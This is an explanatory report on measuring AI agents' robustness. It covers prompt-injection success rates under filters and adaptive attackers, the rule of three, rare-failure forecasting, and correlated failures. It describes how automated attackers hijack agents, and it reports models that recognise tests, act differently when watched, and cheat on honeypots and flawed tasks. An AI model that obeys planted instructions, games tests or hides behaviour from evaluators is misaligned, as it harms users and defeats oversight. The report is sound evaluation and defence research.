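Browser agents have improved the most. Anthropic tested several models against injections written by professional attackers, making ten attempts in each of 129 web environments kept out of the models' training. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of environments where at least one attempt succeeded.

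| Model, with chain of thought | No safeguards | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% (71 of 129) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% (9 of 129) | 0% |

Filters provided nearly all of Opus 4.8's protection. In May, VentureBeat reported an attack success rate of 0.5% for that model with the safeguards available then, so the filters also seem to have improved. Opus 5 was much more robust even without filters.

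Greater general ability evidently does not by itself make a model more robust. Mythos 5 is more capable than Sonnet 5, but without safeguards it was hijacked about thirty times as often. It also did much worse than Mythos Preview, an earlier model in its line, for which VentureBeat gives a hijacking rate of 5.9%.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its title on zero successful attacks in 129 environments, a result that applies only with auto mode on, as the article explains. The true success rate could still be above zero. More importantly, nobody was adjusting the attacks to beat auto mode. Anthropic explains in the September card, which repeats the test with 110 environments, that attackers developed the injections against the older Opus 4.7 and testers then applied them to newer models. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 again had no failures with auto mode on.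 This is good evidence that the safeguards stop existing attacks, but weaker evidence that they would stop attackers who study them first.

The browser safeguards also don't automatically cover agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, according to VentureBeat. Unless those companies add their own safeguards, the figure without safeguards applies to them.

### What a better attacker can do

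Anthropic tested Claude models as coding agents against Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through search, reinforcement learning and advice from people. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts on each scenario against newer ones.

In the July results, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, down from 7.03% for Opus 4.8. Gray Swan then built a stronger version of Shade by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. The September card gives results for both versions of Shade, again as shares of all attempts.

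| Model, with chain of thought | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The probes blocked most of the attacks on Opus 5, but the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. An attacker who makes 200 attempts is almost certain to get at least one past a filter that lets through 18% of them.

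Anthropic regards this as a stress test, not a forecast. The attacker had practised on the scenarios used in the test, whereas real attackers rarely know exactly how a system is set up and may be detected if they try repeatedly. This is a good reason not to treat 91% as the risk to ordinary users. But the same objection applies to the low figures, because the earlier attacker had also practised on those scenarios. Opus 5's low rate in July was partly due to that attacker's limits.

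The results also cast doubt on a common argument for combining defences, which assumes that their failures are independent. Two defences that each stop 80% of attacks would then stop 96% together. The probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 to a fifth of its previous level. The same reduction for Sonnet 5 would have lowered the rate from 19.5% to about 4%, but it fell only to 15.8%. The probes apparently also missed most of the attacks that succeeded against Sonnet 5.

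One of Anthropic's safeguards against misuse made prompt attacks a bigger problem, because it exposed users to an older model that was easier to hijack. When the company's filters flag a request as a possible attempt to get help with hacking, they pass it to this model, Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of the requests to Fable 5.1 went to Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks were among these, and none were among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks that went to Opus 4.8, since the filters may have removed the most dangerous ones. Anthropic says that it is working on how its filters interact.

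Other researchers have found that defences do worse when attackers adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a paper by researchers from several laboratories, reports that adaptive attackers defeated most of twelve published defences. Anthropic cites the paper in both cards. In 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that usually got past auto mode in Anthropic's coding agent when the agent was running Opus 5, according to Willison (2026).

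*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested jailbreaks on the two models using 7,826 harmful requests. Three other models judged each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted over several attempts.

Training has made less progress with openly harmful requests to coding agents. Anthropic gave its models 61 such requests, including some for malware, and ran each ten times without extra filters. Opus 5 refused 89.0% of the time, about the same as Opus 4.8 (89.4%), even though Opus 5 was far better at resisting prompt injection.

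### Training on near-copies

The stronger version of Shade had trained on more varied attacks, and variety matters for defence too. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a larger collection of attacks can produce a weaker defence if many of them are near-copies of each other.

They ran two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small open models on 560 practice tasks and saved every injection that worked. They then retrained each model on each collection, either by reinforcement learning or by having it imitate its own correct behaviour from runs without an attack. They tested the models on 40 new tasks with three unfamiliar kinds of attack, two of which got about 250 attempts per task. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best.

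| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% |

PISmith collected more attacks in all four cases, but in three of them the model trained on its attacks was easier to hijack than the other trained model. This doesn't mean that training made either model worse than it would have been without training.

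"Three out of four" overstates the evidence. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the largest gap is 19 hijacked tasks versus 11, and that the researchers had picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked. The other three gaps are only one or two tasks each. For Llama, the two collections were almost the same size (1,671 and 1,783 attacks), so those results are weak evidence about the effect of size. Only Qwen3-4B had a large difference, with 4,282 attacks from RL-Hammer and 7,132 from PISmith.

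The proposed explanation is more convincing than the table alone. An attack tool trained by reinforcement learning gets the same reward for repeating a successful trick as for finding a new one. If it learns to tell an agent that the user's task is already finished, for example, it may use that trick everywhere. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that the tool satisfied these features by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on the resulting attacks therefore gets thousands of texts that use only a few distinct tricks.

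He and colleagues tested this by having a language model describe how each attack worked, then reducing the descriptions to a short list of basic strategies. They scored how well these strategies explained attacks of a kind the tool had not produced, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2 early in training, although the tool kept finding successful attacks. PISmith's score stagnated or fell.

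The PIPETTE system adds a reward for new strategies. Each successful attack is scored by how fully known strategies explain it, and the reward is 1 minus that score. An attack that scores 0.9 receives 0.1, while a more original one that scores 0.2 receives 0.8. PIPETTE rebuilds the list of known strategies as it runs, so the reward for repeating a new strategy soon falls. With this reward, the score on Qwen3-4B reached about 0.6.

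PIPETTE also trains the agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, attacks written in advance almost never worked. Attackers who revised their injections over about 250 attempts still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model.

The study is a good reason not to be reassured when a company says it has trained its agent on thousands or millions of attacks. The number of distinct strategies matters more, and a developer can count only those it has found. However, the study's models are much smaller than those in commercial products, and the best developers may already look for varied attacks.

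### What the defences cost

An agent can avoid prompt injections by abandoning its task whenever something looks suspicious. Refusing is the right response to a jailbreak, but a user targeted by a prompt injection still wants the task done.

He et al. counted how many ordinary tasks the models completed before and after training when nobody was attacking. Before training, Qwen3-4B completed 61.9%. After standard adversarial training, it completed between 49.5% and 60.8%, depending on the method and the collection of attacks. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 40.2% to between 15.5% and 29.9%. The versions of Llama trained by imitation were the hardest to hijack but completed less than half as many tasks as before.

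The researchers suggest that the usual reward is too crude. In reinforcement learning, the agent gets 1 for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker, and 0 otherwise. An agent that ignores the attack but stops too soon gets the same 0 as one that sends the attacker the user's files, and the reward doesn't identify which decision was wrong. PIPETTE gives feedback on individual tokens instead. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed 64.9% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original, so hardening a model doesn't have to make it less useful.

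Large commercial models seem to lose less helpfulness. Anthropic gave its coding agents 61 permitted requests that might look suspicious, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 both helped 99.8% of the time. Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of harmful requests, more than either Opus model, but helped with only 91.6% of the permitted ones. Anthropic had found the same trade-off when it compared Sonnet 5 with the earlier Sonnet 4.6.

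Filters also interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic says in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it set Fable 5's misuse filters cautiously and that they sometimes catch harmless requests. They trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, which could mean almost one interruption a week for someone with 20 sessions a week. When a filter triggers, the user gets an answer from a less capable model instead of a refusal.

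Because real attacks are rare, even an accurate filter can flag far more harmless pages than malicious ones. Suppose one web page in 100,000 contains a planted instruction, and a filter catches 99% of those pages but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It will flag about 100 harmless pages for every attack it stops. A less sensitive filter would interrupt users less often but miss more attacks. A hundred interruptions per attack stopped may be acceptable if the agent can transfer money, but probably not if it can only summarise the news, so an agent with fewer permissions can use a less sensitive filter.

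## What evaluations can and cannot establish

With its browser safeguards on, Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in all 129 of Anthropic's test environments. But even if one environment in 200 were vulnerable, a sample of 129 would include no vulnerable ones about half the time.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose every environment has the same chance p of a successful attack, independently of the others. The chance that n environments all stay clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, we can ask which p would make such a result only 5% likely:

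(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

When a test finds no failures in n independent trials, the rule of three gives 3/n as an upper bound on the failure rate. For 129 environments, the bound is 2.3%. The confidence level is 95%, which means that someone who applied the rule to many tests would get a true bound at least 95% of the time.

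Anthropic's attackers made ten attempts in each environment, so the 2.3% is an upper bound on the share of environments in which at least one of ten attempts succeeds. Counting all 1,290 attempts as separate trials would lower the bound to 0.23%, but attempts in the same environment are not independent.

With the same safeguards, the older Claude Opus 4.8 failed in one environment, which raises its upper bound to about 3.6%. The test is therefore much too small to show that Opus 5 is safer than Opus 4.8 when the safeguards are on.

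The rule also assumes that the test environments are a random sample of the environments where people will use the agent. Anthropic's were not, because professional attackers wrote the injections. Ordinary web pages are probably less dangerous, so the bound may well be too pessimistic for ordinary browsing.

It may be far too optimistic for an adaptive attacker, who breaks the sampling assumption by not choosing environments at random. A new attack technique also changes p itself, as happened when Gray Swan improved its automated attacker.

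### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Testing a stricter requirement takes many more trials. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out a rate above 1 in a million takes 3 million. If one trial fails, the second test takes about 4.7 million trials in total.

Engineers faced this problem when aircraft makers began to use software to control functions whose failure could destroy a plane. The usual requirement was at most one such failure per billion hours of flight. No feasible amount of testing could show that software met this requirement, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) and Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion hours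 without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the software or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone should expect after a long run without failures. They worked with hours of operation, but the calculation is similar for separate trials. Suppose that before the test every failure rate from 0 to 1 seems equally likely, an assumption known as a uniform prior. By Bayes' rule, n clean trials make each rate p more or less plausible in proportion to (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging over all the rates, the chance that the next m trials are also clean is

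(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After a long run of clean environments, the chance that an equally long clean run will follow is barely more than half. After 129 clean environments, for example, there is a 50.2% chance that the next 129 will all be clean. The chance is at least 90% only for the next 14 or fewer.

A uniform prior is too pessimistic for most products, because it implies an expected failure rate of 50% before testing. But that objection supports Littlewood and Strigini's larger argument that confidence beyond what the tests provide has to come from another source. If an engineer has examined a design and thinks there is an even chance that it cannot fail, the uniform prior applies only to the case where it can. After 129 clean trials, the chance that the next 129 are clean is then 99.6%, compared with 50.2% under the uniform prior alone.

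A principled solution can give us reason to expect that a system is secure before we test it. A programmer who uses parameterised queries can explain why a value such as a surname cannot change the SQL command, so a few tests are needed mainly to catch mistakes in applying the method. Nobody has a comparable explanation of why a filter trained on past attacks will stop new ones, so nearly all the evidence has to come from tests.

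Butler and Finelli considered whether very high reliability could be established by combining several systems whose individual failure rates can be measured by testing. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But experiments had shown that programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs. Testing whether the failures are independent would take about as long as testing the combined system directly. Developers who combine training, filters and monitoring face the same difficulty.

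These arguments matter only when the required failure rate is very low. A company that would accept one error in a thousand can test for that rate with 3,000 error-free trials, which an automated test might finish in an afternoon.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

A pass-or-fail test also discards information about how likely a model is to fail. Two models may both refuse a harmful request, although one would comply once in a thousand tries and the other once in a trillion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such differences to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test.

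1. They collect a set of queries, for example 1,000 attempts to get instructions for making a dangerous chemical.
2. For each query, they measure the probability that the model gives the harmful answer. They can ask the same question many times, or read the probability of a particular answer from the model's own predictions.
3. They pick out the ten queries with the highest probabilities. Among 1,000 queries, the tenth highest indicates how bad the worst of 100 would typically be, and the highest does the same for 1,000.
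4. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a straight line and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

A straight line on this plot means that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the illustration below, that factor is two thirds.

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance that the worst query succeeds | Basis |
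|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% | Forecast |

The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, and check whether the forecasts are right.

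Their main experiment tested several Claude models from 2024 on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% were. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give developers false confidence. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

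Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out every other wording of the same information. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote complete answers and a program checked them for a telltale keyword. They correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

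The method can also estimate the total risk from many queries, which can be high even when each query is unlikely to work.

This is an improvement on counting failures, because a developer can act before the first one happens. But a forecast could easily be off by a factor of ten, so if it is 1%, the true rate could be 0.1% or 10%. The experiments covered deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, while companies handle billions of queries. The forecasts also depend on near misses. If a model misbehaves only when a query contains a secret password, queries without the password would show no sign of this, and the fitted line would not predict it.

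Jones and colleagues assume that the queries a deployed system receives come from the same source as the test queries, and that attackers don't adapt. They suggest applying the method to a deployed system so that its operators could update the forecast as people's queries change. This would help with gradual changes, but less with an attacker whose new technique works immediately.

### Waymo's 270 million miles

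A system in use can accumulate far more experience than a laboratory could test. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and relies on their record rather than on a proof that they will drive safely, which nobody has produced. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Compared with human drivers in similar conditions, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury and 95% fewer causing serious injury or worse.

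Injury crashes are common enough for this kind of comparison, but deaths are much rarer. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each death on the road. By the rule of three, a company's cars would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that they had a lower rate.

In November 2026, Waymo's record proved a poor guide to how its cars would handle blocked freeways. On 5 November, three of them drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo paused driverless freeway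 rides everywhere.

The regulator had restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May. The company made corrections and gradually resumed the rides from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones.

The crash figures and the ban are compatible. Cars can have a low crash rate averaged over all roads and still be dangerous in one kind of situation, and Waymo had offered passengers freeway trips in California only since November 2025. The November incidents would not have changed the crash statistics, because the cars hit nobody. The regulator was reacting to near misses, much as Jones and colleagues do with language models.

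Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the figures are hard to interpret because Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. Many of the 270 million miles were driven by a system that no longer exists. This problem is worse for language models, whose developers replace the whole model every few months, sometimes with one that is easier to hijack.

Waymo has a large advantage over the developers of browser agents because most road hazards are accidental, whereas attackers deliberately search for inputs that make browser agents fail.

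### Noisy measurements

Even a test that resembles real use may give an inaccurate result. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) reports that common test sets for jailbreak resistance contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some studies use as few as 40. If attacks succeed on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, so two defences with measured attack success rates of 45% and 55% on a test of that size may be equally good.

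Small improvements are especially hard to detect. Suppose a new defence cuts the attack success rate from 10% to 5%. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, researchers would need to test about 430 prompts with the defence and about 430 different prompts without it.

Larger samples reduce random error but don't correct mistakes in the set-up. Beyer and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with GCG, a standard automated attack that searches for a string of tokens to add to a harmful request. They varied details that many papers don't report, such as how the software formats the conversation and how precisely it stores the model's weights. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. It fell to 47% when they left out the system message, which gives the model standing instructions at the start of a conversation. A researcher could test ten thousand prompts with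 any of these set-ups and get a precise figure that another laboratory would fail to reproduce.

Some evaluation errors make a defence look stronger than it is. On Llama-2-7B, mishandling one invisible space token reduced an attack's success rate by 28%. The error causes no crash or warning, so the weaker attack looks like a better defence. Beyer and colleagues recommend larger shared test sets, standard set-ups and confidence intervals, but accept that a small study can still show that an idea is worth pursuing.

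Testers may also overlook failures that did happen. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that the search had left out a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

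The rule of three gives a weaker bound when testers miss failures. If they notice only a share d of the failures, a clean result across n environments gives an upper bound of 3/(d × n) on the failure rate, but testers seldom know d. With 129 environments and half of the failures going unnoticed, the bound rises from 2.3% to 4.7%.

### Inputs the tests leave out

Distribution shift is harder to correct because it involves inputs that nobody tested. Beyer and colleagues point out that the prompts in common jailbreak tests are mostly short, in English and limited to a single message. Real users also write in other languages and have long conversations, where models may be less safe.

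Suppose 90% of real use resembles the 129 environments and 10% resembles nothing in the test. The 2.3% bound applies only to the 90%. The model might fail on all of the rest, so its overall failure rate could be as high as about 12%. A million more tests of the same kind would lower this figure only to 10%.

Developers can test more of the ways people use a system by drawing test questions from real conversations or by releasing it to a small group first. Neither method fully solves the problem, because people change what they do when they get a better model. A user who trusts an assistant to summarise emails may let the next version answer them, and a test built from last year's conversations will contain few examples of that.

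Testers can often use templates to generate school mathematics problems that a benchmark is missing, as in GSM-Symbolic, and still know the right answers. Distribution shift is therefore easier to manage for some reasoning errors than for prompt attacks, where the missing inputs include techniques that nobody has thought of yet.

### Models that recognise tests

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Recent models can often distinguish the two. A test scenario may contain a fictional company with an implausible name, or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave, and a model trained on a lot of writing about AI safety may recognise these as signs of a test.

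*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an automated audit in which Anthropic puts a model in many different situations and looks for bad behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 for signs that the model was treating the situation as a test. A score of 1 means the readings contain no such signs. From 2 to 5, the signs are weak or have no connection to anything the model did. At 6 or above, they are connected to a specific choice or action. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model scored 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

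The 43% therefore measures neither the share of tests the model recognised nor the share in which it behaved better than it would have in real use. The share it recognised could be higher, since a model may recognise a test without acting on it. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much test awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

A model that notices it is being tested may look either safer or more dangerous than it is. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that such models sometimes try to pass the test, but may also comply more readily with harmful requests because nothing real seems to be at stake.

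*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that did measure the effect for Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2. The experiment used a honeypot, a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line at the start to say that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

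Peralice calls the findings very tentative, and had chosen this line because it had the most revealing effect in earlier work. Real tests are usually less obvious. Still, the experiment shows that a leading model's behaviour can depend heavily on whether it believes it is being tested. Fable 5.2 also very rarely cheated on most of the honeypots in a larger collection, but it cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. The honeypot results alone would have made it look unusually honest.

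Developers have tried to train test awareness away, with little success so far. A speaker in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes removing every example that showed awareness from the early part of a training run, then seeing awareness increase again later in the run. Reading a model's chain of thought also doesn't reliably reveal test awareness. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without mentioning this in its written reasoning, and researchers discovered it only by examining the model's internal activity.

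Test awareness is a bigger problem for some of the failures in this report than for others. A model that can't add a long list of numbers still can't when it notices it is being tested. It could get easy sums wrong on purpose, but then the test would understate its ability. Obeying a suspicious instruction is more like a choice, so an agent might ignore a planted instruction because the web page looks like part of a test, then follow a similar one on a page that looks real.

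### METR's review of Anthropic's methods

Outside reviewers have raised the same concern about a different risk, misalignment, in which a model pursues unintended aims. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR mainly disagreed about how sensitive Anthropic's tests were, given that the model might recognise them as tests. METR also said that it was more confident in its overall judgement because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

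In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined Anthropic's broader claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent it. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

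The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but METR says nothing was redacted and none of its conclusions changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes.

These findings don't show that tests of prompt injection or arithmetic are unreliable. An agent that falls for a planted email isn't hiding anything, and testers can check whether it sent the message. A misaligned model might have a reason to hide its behavior, so testers have more cause to doubt a clean result.

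A clean result is more reassuring when the test was more likely to find the problem. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw, and we run a test that never raises a false alarm. If the test would detect the flaw nine times out of ten, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1%. If it would detect the flaw three times out of ten, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 7%.

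## The argument that mitigations are enough, premise by premise

People who defend mitigations usually argue that a guarantee is unnecessary, not that a filter or a training method provides one. The strongest form of their argument applies to one use of a model at a time and has four premises.

1. A system is good enough for a use if the expected harm is tolerable, even if the system sometimes fails.
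2. Mitigations can make failures rare enough for that use.
3. We can know that they have done so.
4. People notice the remaining failures, the damage is limited, and developers can repair what went wrong.

Doctors reason similarly when they prescribe a drug whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have measured how often it helps and how often it harms. If all four premises hold for an assistant that sorts a company's email, a proof of its security would add little, though the premises might still fail for an assistant that pays the company's invoices.

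### Deceived employees and identical copies

Companies already depend on people whom fraudsters can fool. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million after fraudsters used AI-generated imitations of its executives, according to a study by the American think tank CSIS, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Firms still employ people without proof that they are immune to fraud, but they limit what one employee can pay out, ask for a second signature on large sums, and accept some losses. By the same standard, an agent working under the same limits would seem acceptable if attackers fooled it less often than they fool an employee.

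Unlike a thousand employees, however, a thousand copies of one model share the same weaknesses. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, whom CSIS quotes, said that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". For example, suppose that 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing £100,000 to a hijacked agent.

| Total loss across all companies | If agents fail independently | If they all fail together |
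|---|---|---|
| Average per year | £10 million | £10 million |
| In a typical year | £8 million to £12 million | Nothing |
| Average over the worst 1% of years | About £13 million | £1 billion |

An insurer with £15 million in reserve could cover almost any year of independent failures, but a single shared failure would bankrupt it. The average loss is the same in both columns, so we can't use the average alone to judge whether a risk is tolerable.

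In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, US Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) therefore look at the average over the worst outcomes. They show mathematically that when many agents share one underlying model, adding more agents cannot bring this average below a certain floor. Their numbers are illustrative, so they don't establish how high the floor is for any real group of agents.

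Buying AI agents from several developers would help if their models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, checked this on multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that chose among them at random would agree a third of the time. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option 60% of the time on average. In these cases, more accurate models agreed more often, even if they came from different companies.

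This figure may exaggerate how alike the models are. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that a claim of excess agreement depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models, and that hard questions can make unrelated models fail together. One wrong option may be more tempting than the others, to people as well as models. If the answer key has a mistake, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error, which would affect the most accurate models most. But the cause of simultaneous failures matters little to a company that wants protection against them.

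A second study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), requires more caution to interpret. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. Part of this correlation comes from how error is measured. If two forecasters both give an event a 50% chance and it happens, both have the same error, even though neither made a mistake.

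Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who use language models to rank the same applicants for the same job and interview the top quarter. If every employer ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of them would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and careful human recruiters would have rejected them too.

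People who have had similar training also make similar mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write programs from the same specification without talking to each other, and found many shared failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that researchers who repeated the experiment with 48 programs from AI coding agents found many as well. Both people and AI systems therefore share failures, to different degrees, though identical copies of a model are an extreme case.

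Defenders of mitigations can reply that shared weaknesses are easier to fix, because repairing a model repairs every copy, whereas a company has to warn its employees about a new fraud one by one. This helps only if the developer learns of the attack before it reaches most of the copies. The comparison with employees is therefore sound for losses that everyone could absorb even if all the agents failed in the same week. For larger losses, the standard has to limit the worst-case loss as well as the average loss.

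### When a low rate is low enough

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance of default, the share of the money they would lose, and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this to agents:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius.

Blast radius is how far the harm can spread. Training and filters reduce the probability, while limits on what the agent may do reduce the other two factors.

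In July 2026, a single planted instruction hijacked Claude Opus 5 about 0.2% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark. At that rate, a million pages that each contained one such instruction would produce about 2,000 hijackings. How much harm these would do depends on the agent's permissions. The costs below are assumptions.

| What the agent may do | Average cost of a hijacking | Cost of 2,000 hijackings |
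|---|---|---|
| Summarise web pages | £1 | £2,000 |
| Send email from the user's account | £500 | £1 million |
| Make payments of up to £20,000 | £10,000 | £20 million |

The same model could be good enough for the first job and dangerous in the last, so whether its failure rate is low enough depends on what it is used for.

People may also rely on the agent more because the hijacking rate has fallen. Suppose the developer halves the rate to 0.1%, and people then use the agent twice as much, so it encounters two million hostile pages. Attackers still hijack it 2,000 times. If users also let it spend twice as much per payment, the total loss doubles even though the rate has halved.

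The improvement was still worth something. People who use the agent twice as much presumably get about twice as much out of it, so the harm per unit of benefit has halved. This is a real gain if each user bears their own losses. It is less reassuring when the losses fall on other people, such as those whose personal details were in the hijacked mailbox, or when a bank's fraud team can handle only 1,000 cases a year.

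Attackers also respond to how many people use an agent. Nagaraj and Lee consider an attack that costs the same to develop however many companies use the model, but earns more with each victim. If the attack costs £1 million to develop and each victim yields £200, it would bring in only £200,000 against 1,000 agents but £20 million against 100,000. An agent with few users may therefore seem safe partly because attacking it isn't profitable.

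Developers hope to reach much lower failure rates by stacking defences. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the best case for this. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times. But if they always failed under the same conditions, they would all fail 10% of the time, and nine of them would add no protection.

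Even a small overlap in the safeguards' failures has a large effect. If one kind of input makes up 1% of the total and defeats all ten safeguards, the combined failure rate is at least 1%. That is a hundred million times the rate for independent safeguards, and adding an eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would not lower that minimum.

Dung and Mai examined seven methods of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and asked which of seven conditions could make each one fail. Three of the cheapest methods train a model on human ratings, on AI ratings, or on the judgement of a weaker supervisor. All three could fail under the same five conditions, which include a sudden jump in the model's abilities and a model that learns early to fake good behaviour. Two other methods, training models to debate each other before a human judge and adjusting a model's internal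 activity, had only one weakness in common.

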